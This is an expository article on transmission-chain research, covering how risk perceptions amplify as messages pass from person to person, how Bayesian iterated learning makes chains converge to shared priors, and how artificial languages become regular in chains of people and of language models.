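In Breithaupt and colleagues' experiment, a retold story could stay surprising after it had lost the event that made it surprising. Similarly, people can forget why a product is supposed to be dangerous but still pass on the impression that it is. Researchers use the term *social amplification of risk* when concern about a hazard grows as people discuss it. The term comes from a framework published in 1988, in which each person or news outlet can strengthen or weaken the signal it receives. *The social amplification of risk framework* describes it as a conceptual framework rather than a theory. Chain experiments can help show when the signal strengthens and when it weakens.

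### Talking about triclosan

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied conversations about triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google results for "Triclosan". A second person then entered the room, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The first person then left, the second talked to a third, and so on.

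The researchers measured facts and attitudes separately. They listed 61 pieces of information from the transcripts, such as a particular side effect in mice, and tracked each one along the chains. Two coders also marked every sentence from the better-informed speaker as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Participants rated the danger before and after their conversations by marking a line from "not dangerous at all" to "extremely dangerous". Hardly anyone had heard of triclosan, so the first rating was about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally.

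Most facts were lost or distorted. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People further along the chain introduced seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. The chains also became less similar to each other. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and this rose to 87% by the tenth position. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

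The attitude toward triclosan changed more consistently, because positive sentences disappeared faster than negative ones. According to Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves, the tenth conversation had 24% as many negative sentences as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. If a chain started with 20 of each, it would end with about five negative sentences and two positive ones, raising the negative share from 50% to 69%. A message can therefore become more alarming even as it loses warnings, without anyone exaggerating.

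Moussaïd and colleagues concluded that people pass on the perception of risk with higher fidelity than the facts. Their main evidence is that people tended to become more worried after hearing a message more negative than their own view, and less worried after hearing a more positive one (the correlation was 0.55). The correlation probably overstates the messages' influence. Both quantities in it are differences from the same initial rating, so random error in that rating would make them correlate even if the messages had no effect. "Fidelity" is also a loose word for an attitude that shifted along the chain. But listeners did seem to pick up the speaker's attitude when most of the original facts had been lost.

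### How a shared view can take over a message

Moussaïd and colleagues built a simple model of this process. Let c be a person's initial concern, from 0 to 1, and let m be the negative share of the positive and negative statements in the message they hear. Their concern then becomes

c + s(m − c)

The number s measures the influence of a message on a scale from 0, where a person ignores it, to 1, where they adopt its position completely. The experiment's estimate was 0.45, so people moved a little less than halfway toward the message's position.

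The listener then becomes the speaker and changes the message. The more concerned they are, the more likely they are to add a negative statement and drop a positive one. If their new concern is 0.6, for example, they have a 60% chance of adding a negative statement and a 40% chance of removing one, but a 40% chance of adding a positive statement and a 60% chance of removing one. (The printed rule swaps positive and negative statements, but only the version given here produces the results that the paper describes.) The next person hears the altered message, becomes more or less concerned, and changes the message again.

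Suppose everyone in a chain starts with a concern of 0.7, and the seed contains 12 reassuring statements and 8 worrying ones, so m is 0.4. The seed lowers the first person's concern to 0.7 + 0.45(0.4 − 0.7) = 0.565. This is still above 0.5, so they are more likely to add a warning than to remove one. The second person then hears a slightly more worrying message, is slightly less reassured, and makes the message slightly more worrying still. Leaving chance aside, the message becomes evenly balanced after about 12 handoffs and contains almost nothing but warnings after about 37. By then it raises people's concern from 0.7 to about 0.83, whereas the seed lowered it. With this group, only a seed with less than about 26% worrying statements would drift toward reassurance.

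A message can also shift by chance. In simulations of 50 handoffs, even a neutral message in a neutral group could end up strongly positive or strongly negative, because a few random changes were enough to start the shift.

The extreme endings depend partly on the rule for changing messages. Under this rule, someone with an initial concern of 0.6 who hears a message that is 90% negative will probably add another warning, even though the message is already more alarming than their own view. If people instead adjusted each message to match their current view, the chain would settle at the group's initial level of concern. It is hard to tell from the experiment which rule people follow. The simulated and real results at the tenth position did not differ significantly, but only ten chains got that far.

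The experiment also did not test whether a group can reverse a message it disagrees with. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) used the same six articles in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* and found that 81% of the articles' positive and negative statements were negative. Groups reversed an opposing message only in the simulations.

Popovic and colleagues replicated both halves of the model, though for only one link. They asked 141 people to read the articles and write a message telling someone else about triclosan. About half had just given a speech and done mental arithmetic in front of interviewers, which reliably causes stress. The estimated influence of the articles was 0.43 for the unstressed group, close to the original 0.45, and 0.23 for the stressed group. People who were more concerned at the start also wrote more negative messages (a modest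 correlation of 0.29).

But a single retelling did not make the balance of positive and negative statements more negative. About 77% of these statements in the unstressed group's messages were negative, slightly less than in the articles. This is compatible with the model because the group's average concern after reading was about 50 out of 100, and people at that level should add warnings about as often as they remove them.

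### Nuclear power and food additives

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether amplification depends on the kind of danger. Psychologists use the term *dread risk* for dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic, such as nuclear accidents. Jagiello and Hills ran seven chains of eight people on nuclear energy and seven on food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four documents, about 1,500 words in all, that balanced the topic's benefits and dangers, and then wrote a message for the next person.

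Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chains, while those about food additives showed no significant change. But a direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how negativity changed along the chain (p = 0.62), so the data don't establish Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics. It's safer to say that people wrote more negatively about nuclear energy overall, since 74% of the positive and negative statements about it were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The topics also differ in many ways besides dread, and participants had probably heard other people's opinions about both.

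The facts deteriorated at similar rates for both topics. At each handoff, a little over a third of the statements disappeared and more than 40% became distorted. Participants' ratings of the danger rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, again with no significant difference between the topics. The topics did differ in how negatively people wrote, which measuring only lost facts or only the change in people's concern would not have shown.

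People who said they knew more about a topic changed their opinions less and wrote less negative messages, although the second effect was clear only for food additives. Knowledge also weakened the link between receiving a negative message and becoming more worried, but it didn't significantly weaken the link between receiving a negative message and writing one. A well-informed person might therefore stay fairly calm and still pass on a negative message. The participants were not experts, since even the most knowledgeable third rated their own knowledge between 39 and 71 out of 100.

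### Reading the original again

Jagiello and Hills also tested the effect of giving someone later in the chain the original documents. Each chain split in two at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also saw the four original documents.

As in other chain experiments, access to the source made messages more accurate. People who had the source added much more new material and distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% among people who had seen only the fifth person's version. But in the nuclear chains, where negativity had grown, access to the source did not make messages significantly less negative.

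With only seven messages in each branch, this comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement. A University of Warwick press release went further, saying the original information had "virtually no effect" on people's increasingly negative outlook.

A comparison with the start of the nuclear chains is more convincing. The first person and the sixth person with source access read the same documents, but the sixth had also read the fifth person's message and wrote a significantly more negative one (p = 0.004). Jagiello and Hills think the fifth person's message led readers to look for negative facts in the documents and disregard the positive ones. If so, attaching the original brief to an alarming summary of a project might remind readers of a forgotten deadline without changing their impression that the project is in trouble.

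### When concern does not grow

Moussaïd and Gaissmaier later worked with other researchers on a flu-vaccination experiment (Giese, Neth and colleagues, 2020, *The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers*). The team selected 208 people with negative attitudes to the vaccine and 221 with positive ones, and put them into chains of three, some like-minded and others mixed. According to the University of Konstanz's *Immune to influence*, the researchers expected like-minded groups to become more extreme, especially groups that opposed vaccination.

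People selected information that fitted their attitudes and found it more convincing, but they rarely changed their minds, and anti-vaccine attitudes did not grow. In terms of the triclosan model, people still slanted the messages, but the messages had almost no influence on them, so no feedback loop developed. This makes sense if amplification mainly affects topics on which people have yet to form an opinion. The chains may also have been too short, and the first person passed on hardly any of the material, which left little for the others to distort.

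The vaccine experiment also found no general preference for negative information. Such a preference could have produced much of the negativity in the triclosan and nuclear chains, even without the influence of people's existing views. Some other experiments do suggest that bad news survives retelling better simply because it is bad. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues had 92 chains of four people pass on a story with good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the ambiguous events became increasingly negative. Making participants anxious did not strengthen the effect, although the researchers had predicted it would.

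News seems to change in a similar way. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) describes research by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim in which news stories lost factual detail and became more opinionated and more negative as they were retold. Penn Today reports that the research had 11,000 participants. Chains of language models, by contrast, can make a text less emotional.

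The advantage of bad news also depends on whether people have to retell a story or only decide whether to share it. Acerbi changed one detail of a story to make it negative, threatening or disgusting, and compared each version with a neutral one. Chains preserved more of the negative and threatening stories, but disgust made no difference. When other people only had to say whether they would share the stories online, they favored the negative version over the neutral one, but not the threatening version. Threats may therefore be easier to remember and retell without making people more willing to share a story.

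Other experiments found that people favour more positive material. In two of the studies in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content*, participants more often chose to pass on positive, unexciting stories. The chain experiment in *Social transmission favours the morally good over the merely arousing* found an advantage for morally good content. The purpose of a retelling may also matter. Breithaupt and colleagues cite a study in which people exaggerated the risk warnings on medical labels after experimenters prompted them to pay attention to risk.

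## Why chains drift toward what the transmitters expect

Bartlett, Allport and Postman, and the triclosan researchers all thought that people change a message to fit what they already think. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions, the seed has no effect after enough handoffs, and what people in the chain believe depends only on the prior they share. They were studying how languages change as each generation learns from the last, but the proof is not specific to language, and Xu and Griffiths later applied it to serial reproduction.

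### A note about a meeting

Suppose people pass on the day of a meeting by handwritten note. Each person reads a note, settles on a day, and writes a new note for the next person. Their "Tuesday" and "Thursday" look alike, and one note in ten looks like the wrong day. Before reading a note, everyone thinks there is an 80% chance the meeting is on Tuesday and a 20% chance it is on Thursday, which is their prior.

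Now take 100 notes, 80 from people who mean Tuesday and 20 from people who mean Thursday:

| | Looks like "Tuesday" | Looks like "Thursday" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writer means Tuesday | 72 | 8 |
| Writer means Thursday | 2 | 18 |

Of the 74 notes that look like "Tuesday", 72 mean Tuesday, so a reader can be 97% sure. Of the 26 that look like "Thursday", only 18 mean Thursday, so a reader should be just 69% sure. These revised probabilities are the *posterior*, and the calculation is an example of Bayes' rule. If h is a hypothesis (the day) and d is the data (the note), the rule is

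P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the chance of seeing that note if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the overall chance of seeing that note.

A reader still has to pick a day. Griffiths and Kalish assume that people *sample* from the posterior, choosing each hypothesis with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. Of the people who read "Thursday", 69% therefore choose Thursday and 31% choose Tuesday. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in learning experiments often do choose each option about as often as it is likely to be right.

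### Why the seed stops mattering

Suppose we run 100 chains, and at some point 80 of the current writers mean Tuesday. The table shows the notes from all 100 writers. Of the 74 people who read "Tuesday", 72 choose Tuesday, and so do 8 of the 26 who read "Thursday", which makes 80 again. Some people choose a different day from the one the writer before them meant, but equal numbers switch in each direction.

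The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses and any kind of message. If beliefs currently follow the prior, each message d turns up with probability P(d), and the share of readers who adopt hypothesis h is

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

where Σ means adding up over all possible messages. The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The second works because someone who believes h has to send some message or other, so the probabilities P(d | h) add up to 1.

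So once beliefs match the prior, they stay that way. They reach it because the chance of a switch depends on which day the writer means. If the writer means Thursday, the next person has a 37% chance of choosing Tuesday, because they may misread the note or may read it correctly and doubt it. If the writer means Tuesday, the chance of a switch to Thursday is only 9%. Tuesday's share therefore grows until it has four times as many chains as Thursday. At that point, about 7.5 chains in every 100 switch in each direction at each handoff. If every chain starts with a writer who means Thursday, 37% of readers believe Tuesday after one handoff, 57% after two, 77% after five and nearly 80% after ten. If every chain starts with Tuesday, the share falls from 100% toward 80%.

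Even after many steps, a fifth of the chains are on Thursday rather than Tuesday at any given time, and each chain still switches occasionally. The theorem describes the distribution across many chains, so a single chain, such as one of those Bartlett printed, may well end on a version that its participants would have thought unlikely.

Statisticians already used a procedure of this kind, called a *Gibbs sampler*, to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. To sample pairs of unknown quantities, the procedure picks a value for the first given the second, then a new value for the second given the first, and repeats. In a transmission chain, each person picks a hypothesis given the last message, then a message given that hypothesis. The connection was useful because statisticians had already shown that the distance between the sampler's current distribution and its final one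 shrinks geometrically, by some standard measures.

The seed does keep its influence if a chain can never reach some hypotheses from others. If everyone's handwriting were perfectly clear, a chain that began with Thursday would stay there forever, however much people expected Tuesday. Something similar happened in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), where the language model BERT repeatedly replaced single words in a sentence. Once "Papua New Guinea" appeared, it was very hard to remove, because any two of the words make the third almost certain.

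### How quickly the seed fades

Many messages contain a quantity rather than a choice between two answers. Xu and Griffiths analysed the case of someone who glimpses a fish and has to reproduce its width. Let m be the average width the person expects, and let s² be the variance of the prior, which measures how much they expect fish to differ. Let v be the variance of the noise, meaning the random error in what they see. If both the prior and the noise follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, then the best estimate after seeing a width x is

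kx + (1 − k)m, where k = s²/(s² + v)

This is a compromise between what the person saw and what they expected. When the noise is small compared with the variety of fish, k is close to 1 and the person mostly trusts what they saw. As the noise grows, k falls toward 0 and they come to rely mostly on m.

The next person does the same with the reproduction, so each link multiplies the expected distance from m by k. If the seed has width x₀, the expected width after n links is

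m + kⁿ(x₀ − m)

With s² = 1 and v = 0.25, k is 0.8. If people expect fish to be 4 cm wide and the seed is 7 cm wide, the average is 6.4 cm after one link, 5.0 cm after five and 4.3 cm after ten. About a third of the original 3 cm difference remains after five links and a ninth after ten.

More noise makes the drift faster, but the average ends up at m in every case. If v rises to 1, k falls to 0.5 and only 3% of the difference is left after five links. If v falls to 0.01, k is about 0.99 and it takes about 70 links to lose half of the difference. Five such links would preserve 95% of it, so the theorem gives little reason to worry about a short chain of very careful people.

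Random error didn't move the average width of the copied handaxes, but noise moves the average here because people who can't trust what they saw rely more on what they expected. If fish really do vary around 4 cm, leaning toward 4 cm makes one person's estimate more accurate on average. In a chain, though, each person makes the same correction to a figure that earlier people have already corrected.

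### People who always choose the likeliest answer

The theorem assumes that people sample from the posterior. They might instead *maximize*, always choosing the most probable hypothesis. In the fish model, the average width follows the same path toward m either way, but the variance differs. With the numbers above, the variance eventually settles at 1.25 if people sample and at 0.69 if they maximize, assuming that they reproduce what they remember with the same noise in both cases.

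When people choose between separate hypotheses, maximizing can change the result completely. Someone who reads "Thursday" is 69% sure of Thursday, so a maximizer always accepts the day they read. Misreadings are equally common in both directions, so the chains end up evenly split between the two days and the prior has no influence. But if half of the notes are too smudged to read, a maximizer who gets one of those always guesses Tuesday. A chain on Thursday then has a 55% chance of switching at each handoff, a chain on Tuesday has a 5% chance, and 92% of chains end up on Tuesday. The result would still be 92% if people initially thought Tuesday only 51% likely. If people sampled instead, 80% of chains would end up on Tuesday, with or without the smudges.

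These numbers come from a two-language example that Griffiths and Kalish analysed. For a wide range of priors, the outcome with maximizers depended on how noisy the data were and how often the data failed to distinguish the languages, but not on the strength of the prior.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, showed how large the exaggeration can be. Their imaginary languages had four meanings, each of which took one of four classes of expression, so there were 256 possible languages. Four of these were completely regular, with all the meanings in the same class. Learners had a slight preference for regularity, and their prior gave these four languages a combined probability of 2.3%. Learners who maximized ended up with one of the four 58% of the time when each heard ten examples from the previous speaker, and 84% when each heard only three.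 With fewer examples, more languages fit what a learner has heard, so a slight preference more often determines which one the learner chooses.

A strong tendency at the end of a chain therefore doesn't prove that anyone in it had strong expectations. The later journal article, *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), argues that if weak and strong biases produce the same languages, natural selection has little to act on, and the genes responsible for the strength of the bias can drift.

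It's hard to know which rule people follow, and they may follow different rules in different tasks. Researchers have more control over language models. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) set GPT-4's temperature to 1 so that the model would behave more like someone who samples.

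### When people have different priors

The proof also requires everyone in the chain to have the same prior. If their priors differ, the chain often doesn't settle at the average. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated people learning how often an artificial language follows a grammatical rule. Each learner heard ten sentences and produced ten for the next learner.

One group had a weak prior in favour of the rule. Its members behaved as if they had already heard three sentences, two of which followed it. The other group had a stronger prior against the rule, as if its members had already heard eleven sentences, one of which followed it. If both groups then hear ten sentences, five of which follow the rule, the first group expects it to apply 54% of the time (7 in 13) and the second expects 29% (6 in 21). The first group has moved about three quarters of the way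 from its original expectation to the 50% it heard, and the second has moved less than half of the way.

Chains made up only of the group with the weak prior settled at following the rule 67% of the time, and chains made up only of the group with the strong prior settled at 9%, as the theorem predicts. Chains that mixed the groups equally settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two priors. Within these mixed chains, the group with the weak prior followed the rule only 36% of the time, far below its prior of 67%, and the group with the strong prior followed it 17.5% of the time, above its prior of 9%.

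A small minority can have an even larger effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference, and 5% behaved as if they had already heard about a hundred sentences that nearly all followed the rule. Their priors averaged 52%, but the population eventually followed the rule almost 80% of the time. When Navarro and colleagues made every learner maximize, adoption was almost complete by the hundredth link.

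Passing on more information gives the minority more influence. In the model, the same mixture settles at 61% if each learner hears ten sentences and at 78% if each hears 100. Learners with no preference copy a large sample more faithfully, so what the minority adds lasts longer.

Navarro and colleagues also asked 320 people in the United States and Australia who would be prime minister after the 2016 Australian election, after telling them what a slightly drunk but well-informed friend had recommended. The researchers then built chains by treating one person's answer as the next person's recommendation. Most Americans took the friend's advice, while Australians tended to choose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend had said. A chain needed only about 10% to 20% Australians for Turnbull to become its most common answer. Here the most influential people knew the subject, so this kind of influence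 can make a chain more accurate. In the simulations, however, strong priors had the same advantage whether or not they were justified.

Strong priors don't always shift the average. People with extreme views roughly cancel out if they are equally common on both sides, and groups with equally strong priors don't necessarily distort the result either.

Even when everyone in a chain has the same prior, the chain can drift away from that prior if people misjudge how the messages were produced. Navarro and colleagues imagine jurors who each think there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff should win. Each juror sees how the previous one voted and treats that vote as 90% reliable evidence. But the previous juror saw the same trial and has no other information, so each juror counts the trial evidence twice. In the long run, 67% of the votes go to the plaintiff.

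### Cultural attraction theory

*Cultural attraction theory*, which Nicolas Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips and others developed from Dan Sperber's idea of an attractor, offers a broader explanation of why chains converge. An attractor is a form that versions change toward, for whatever reason. The cause may be people's expectations, but it may also be the materials they use, the effort a version takes to produce, or what they want from their audience. For example, a recipe that cooks copy onto small cards will get shorter even if they all expect recipes to be long.

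Some of the rumor experiments support this broader view. Allport and Postman's volunteers left out more details in front of an audience, and Lyons and Kashima's participants adjusted their stories to fit what they thought their listeners believed. Both effects could occur without any change in what people expected to be true.

The two accounts overlap, however, because Griffiths and Kalish define the prior as everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for someone to adopt, including the limits of memory. A poor memory for unusual names can count as part of the prior, even though people wouldn't normally call it a belief. The definition leaves out causes that affect only what people write or say, but the theorem allows for these too, as long as the next person knows about them. For example, if every cook leaves the salt out of a written recipe and every reader knows this, the readers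 will put it back.

Researchers could tell the accounts apart by asking people privately what they remember before they write their version. If people remember a surprising detail but leave it out, the change comes from how they communicate rather than from what they inferred. If they have already replaced it with something more ordinary, expectations are the better explanation.

Another test would keep the same kind of people and the same seed but change the audience. If a shared prior explains the drift, and people understand how the audience affects what others write, their beliefs should end up the same in both conditions. If their beliefs differ, the prior can't be the whole explanation. Making the message harder to read would be a less useful test, because that can also change where a chain of maximizers ends up.

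The theorem makes a riskier prediction than cultural attraction theory. If researchers measure the prior separately, they can use the theorem to predict how often each version should appear at the end of the chain, and an experiment can show that prediction to be wrong. Cultural attraction theory is more likely to be true of any particular chain, but mainly because it allows so many causes. Unless researchers say in advance which causes matter and which way they push, almost any result will fit the theory.

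In Xu and Griffiths' controlled experiment, students produced fish narrower than their training predicted, but the cause is unclear. The students may have believed that fish are usually narrow, or they may have tended to make any shape too narrow when adjusting it on a screen. Repeating the experiment with plain ellipses would help show which explanation is right.

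## How repeated learning makes languages regular and removes exceptions

In the fish experiments, each person saw every width they had to reproduce, but children learning a language hear only a limited number of sentences. Researchers call this limit the *learning bottleneck*. Children work out how to say everything else from the sentences they hear, and then provide the examples for the next generation. A child who has heard enough plurals ending in "-s" can form the plural of a new noun, so the rule is passed on even if the child never hears most of its examples. An irregular plural such as "oxen" is passed on only if the child hears it.

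### An alien language

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, built this bottleneck into chains of human learners. They asked students to learn an "alien" language of written words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle, with an arrow showing whether it moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. In the seed language, every picture had its own random word of two to four syllables, so knowing the word for a black bouncing square did not help a learner guess the word for a black bouncing circle.

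Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten students. Each student studied the words for only 14 of the 27 pictures, six times each, and then typed a word for every picture. These answers became the language for the next student, who studied a new random selection of 14. The students were trying to copy the language as well as they could. They didn't know they were in a chain, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they hadn't studied.

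To measure how well students learned the language, Kirby and colleagues compared each student's word for a picture with the previous student's word for it. They counted the fewest letters they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, and adjusted for length. Turning "tupin" into "tupim" takes one replacement in five letters, which gives a distance of 0.2. The average distance over all 27 pictures is the transmission error, where 0 means a perfect copy.

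They also measured structure, the degree to which similar pictures had similar words. For every pair of pictures, they counted how many features differed and measured the distance between the two words, then correlated the two sets of numbers. They then reassigned the words to the pictures at random 1,000 times and calculated how many standard deviations the real correlation was above the average for the random assignments.

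Transmission error fell by an average of 0.75 over the ten generations, and structure rose by 5.6 standard deviations. Toward the end of some chains, students reproduced the language perfectly, including the words for pictures they had never seen. They could do this because the chains began with 27 words and ended with only two, four, four and five.

In one chain, everything that moved horizontally came to be called *tuge*, everything that spiralled was called *poi*, and bouncing objects had a word for each shape. Students could guess correctly because the words grouped similar pictures together. If *tuge* had applied to a random set of pictures, they would still have needed to see each one, even with so few words to learn. The language no longer distinguished colours, and the same thing happened in all four chains. One student concluded that "color is not important to these aliens."

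### Why rare exceptions disappear

The chain that produced *poi* also shows how exceptions disappear. The sixth student used *poi* for most spiralling objects, but used *tupin* for blue triangles and squares and *tupim* for red ones. The seventh kept *tupin* only for the blue triangle and *tupim* only for the red square. The eighth called every spiralling object *poi*.

Each picture had a 14 in 27 chance (52%) of being among those the next student studied. Even if students remembered everything they studied, a word for only one picture would therefore have a 52% chance of surviving one handoff and a 4% chance of surviving five. A rule covering all nine spiralling pictures is much more likely to survive, because the chance that a student studies none of them is about 1 in 6,600.

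When an exception is lost, the regular form replaces it, leaving no gap for anyone to notice. A student who hasn't studied the blue triangle calls it *poi*, and the next student may then study that word as one more example of the rule. A rare exception survives only if every student in the chain sees it, whereas students can work out missing regular words from the rule. If an instruction gives a general rule with one exception, the exception may be lost in the same way when people or AI agents restate the instruction.

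In real languages, learners hear some exceptions far more often than others. Suppose each learner hears 1,000 past-tense verbs, and anyone who hears an irregular form keeps using it at the same rate. A form that makes up 1% of those verbs is almost certain to last ten generations. One that makes up 0.1% has a 37% chance of not being heard in each generation and a 1% chance of lasting all ten. This helps explain how a very common form such as "went" can survive even though nobody could work it out from a rule.

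### Keeping the language useful

A language with only two words is easy to learn but not very useful. In a second experiment, with another four chains of ten students, Kirby and colleagues filtered ambiguity out of the training set before each student began. If a word applied to several pictures in the set, the student saw it with only one of them, chosen at random. Nobody told the students about the filter.

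The languages still became easier to learn, with transmission error falling by 0.43, and structure rose by 6.8 standard deviations. But they ended with between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, the words came to have separate parts for colour, shape and motion, so a student who knew the parts could build the right word for a new picture. This pattern appeared by the sixth generation and lasted to the end, although the parts changed. The ninth student's language still had one exception, *renana* for a bouncing red circle.

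The students in both experiments thought they were doing the same task, so habits from their native language can't fully explain why the results differed so much. The difference also doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which assumes that learners know how their examples were produced, because these students didn't know about the filter. However, the filter was only a rough substitute for the need to communicate. No student ever had to understand another, and two of the chains ended with 12 words for 27 pictures.

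Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, replaced the filter with real communication. Pairs of people learned a language and used it with each other, and a new pair then learned from what they had produced. These chains developed words with reusable parts. When new people learned the language but didn't communicate, the words became few and ambiguous, as in the first alien-language experiment. When the same pair kept communicating and nobody new learned the language, the words stayed distinct but unstructured. Kirby and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off. Learning favours a language with a short description, communication favours one that can express many meanings, and words built from reusable parts satisfy both pressures.

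### When two forms compete

Languages also become regular when learners see every item but hear people refer to it inconsistently. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) showed 30 students six objects, ten times each. Most of the objects had two names, which appeared in different proportions. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, they matched the proportions they had seen, using a name 3.6 times if they had seen it three times and 0.9 times if they had seen it once. Six students used only one name for each object.

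When Reali and Griffiths ran the same task in ten chains of five people, every object had just one name by the fourth generation, even though the earlier result suggests that people accept inconsistency.

Their Bayesian model explains how both results can be true. If a learner sees a name x times in N examples, their estimate of how often to use it is

(x + a) / (N + 2a)

where a describes their prior. If a is below 1, they expect one name to dominate, and if it is above 1, they expect a more even mixture. The value that best fitted the chains was 0.026, a very strong expectation of consistency. Yet after seeing a name three times in ten, a learner with this prior estimates 30%, while a learner who considers every proportion equally likely (a = 1) estimates 33%. It would be hard to tell them apart from one round of answers.

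In a chain, the prior matters more because a lost name rarely comes back. In the fitted model, a name that one person uses once in ten answers has a 47% chance of being absent from the next person's answers. Once absent, it has only about a 2% chance of returning with the next person. If people instead chose each name with a probability equal to the frequency they had seen, chance would still eliminate names, but much more slowly, and most objects that started with an even split would still have two names after four links.

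Transmission chains can also make responses less regular. Reali and Griffiths also showed people ten coin flips, nine of which had come up the same way, and asked them to predict ten more. Each person's predictions set the proportions of heads and tails that the next person saw. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved toward an even split, presumably because people expect coins to be fair. In the remaining chain, the first person predicted ten tails, and later people kept making lopsided predictions.

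### Exceptions that survive

Sometimes learners make a language more predictable by creating exceptions. In Smith and Wonnacott's *Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning* (2010), students learned sentences about cows, pigs, giraffes and rabbits, with two made-up words, *fip* and *tay*, marking the plural. In the seed language, every animal took one marker 75% of the time and the other 25%, at random.

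Fifteen people who learned this language on their own used the plural markers in roughly the proportions they had seen, and only three paired markers with animals in a clearly non-random way. But in nine of ten five-person chains, the plural marking had become predictable by the end. Three of those nine languages used a single marker for every animal. The other six kept more than one, but each animal always took the same marker. A typical language of this second kind used *fip* for cows and pigs and *tay* for rabbits and giraffes.

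Smith and Wonnacott measured this with *conditional entropy*, which is the uncertainty about the marker that remains once someone knows the animal. For each animal, it is

−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of plurals with a given marker, and the final score is the average over the animals. The seed language scores 0.81 bits. A language in which rabbits always take *tay* and cows always take *fip* scores zero, even though it uses both markers. Counting the markers alone would have missed most of the change, since their average proportions did not shift significantly along the chains.

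Learners can't work out from a rule that rabbits take *tay*, so the pairing is as arbitrary as *tupin*. It could survive because every learner saw every animal's plural 12 times. This suggests that people tend to remove variation they can't predict and that they lose exceptions they don't encounter, but that they have no general dislike of exceptions.

### Language models as learners

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, tried a similar experiment with Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. Two copies of the model learned from a list in their prompts, which gave random words for groups of coloured shapes. They then played a game in which one copy named a group and the other had to pick it out from four options. The experiment had six chains of eight generations, and each new pair learned from part of the vocabulary the previous pair had produced.

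As with people, the words quickly became easier to learn, but they also became longer and more ambiguous. The share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%, although the models had to communicate, which usually prevents such a drop in human chains. Structure did not rise significantly across generations, even though the researchers passed on only the more structured of the two vocabularies each time.

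Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that there was little pressure on the models to produce compact words because the whole list fitted easily in the prompt. The models also always produced the most likely continuation. Once a word had appeared twice by mistake, it became more likely to appear again, which could have made the duplication worse. Some of these differences from people may therefore come from the set-up.

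Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, compared people and models more directly by having 15 pairs of people play the same game. People were much worse at learning the original words, reproducing 10% correctly compared with the model's 45%. Yet human pairs ended up with shorter words than pairs of models did, and more of their words were distinct (84% compared with 62%). When a person played with a model, the resulting words were closer to those of human pairs. The experiment had no generations, so it shows how people and models differ after one session, but not how far a chain would amplify the difference.

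Models also differ from one another. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o on a made-up language with one regular marker and some exceptions. Adults used the regular marker 65% of the time when five words were regular and four were exceptions, and 52% of the time when three were regular and six were exceptions. o3-mini was similar, at 76% and 57%. GPT-4o almost stopped using the regular marker when exceptions were in the majority, which is somewhat closer to how children behaved, as their use of it fell from 92% to 17%.

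In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied chains in which models learned by training rather than from a prompt. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 passages of text, had the trained models write 50,000 more, and used those to train fresh copies of the original models. After ten generations, irregular English verb forms had declined by 43%. Rare verbs changed first, with "wrung" becoming "wringed" by the third generation. In the tenth generation, "went" still appeared in 94% of the places that called for it. German verbs and Turkish word forms also became more regular.

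The relationship between rarity and regularization closely matched a curve from earlier research on people (R² = 0.94), but Guo and colleagues did not give people the same task. The models had also learned English before the chain began, so they had already seen these verbs. The settings for generating text made common words more likely and excluded the least likely ones, which could have removed some rare forms independently of learning.

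Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of filtering the passages at each generation. Without a filter, a measure of whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of passages made almost no difference. Keeping the 70% that another model scored highest, on tests such as whether a reader could extract answers from them, held the measure at 0.48 and limited the decline in irregular verbs to 15%. They compare this filter to the need to communicate in the human experiments, but the models never had to communicate, and the filter may have worked by discarding badly written text.

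## Using chains to measure the priors of people and language models

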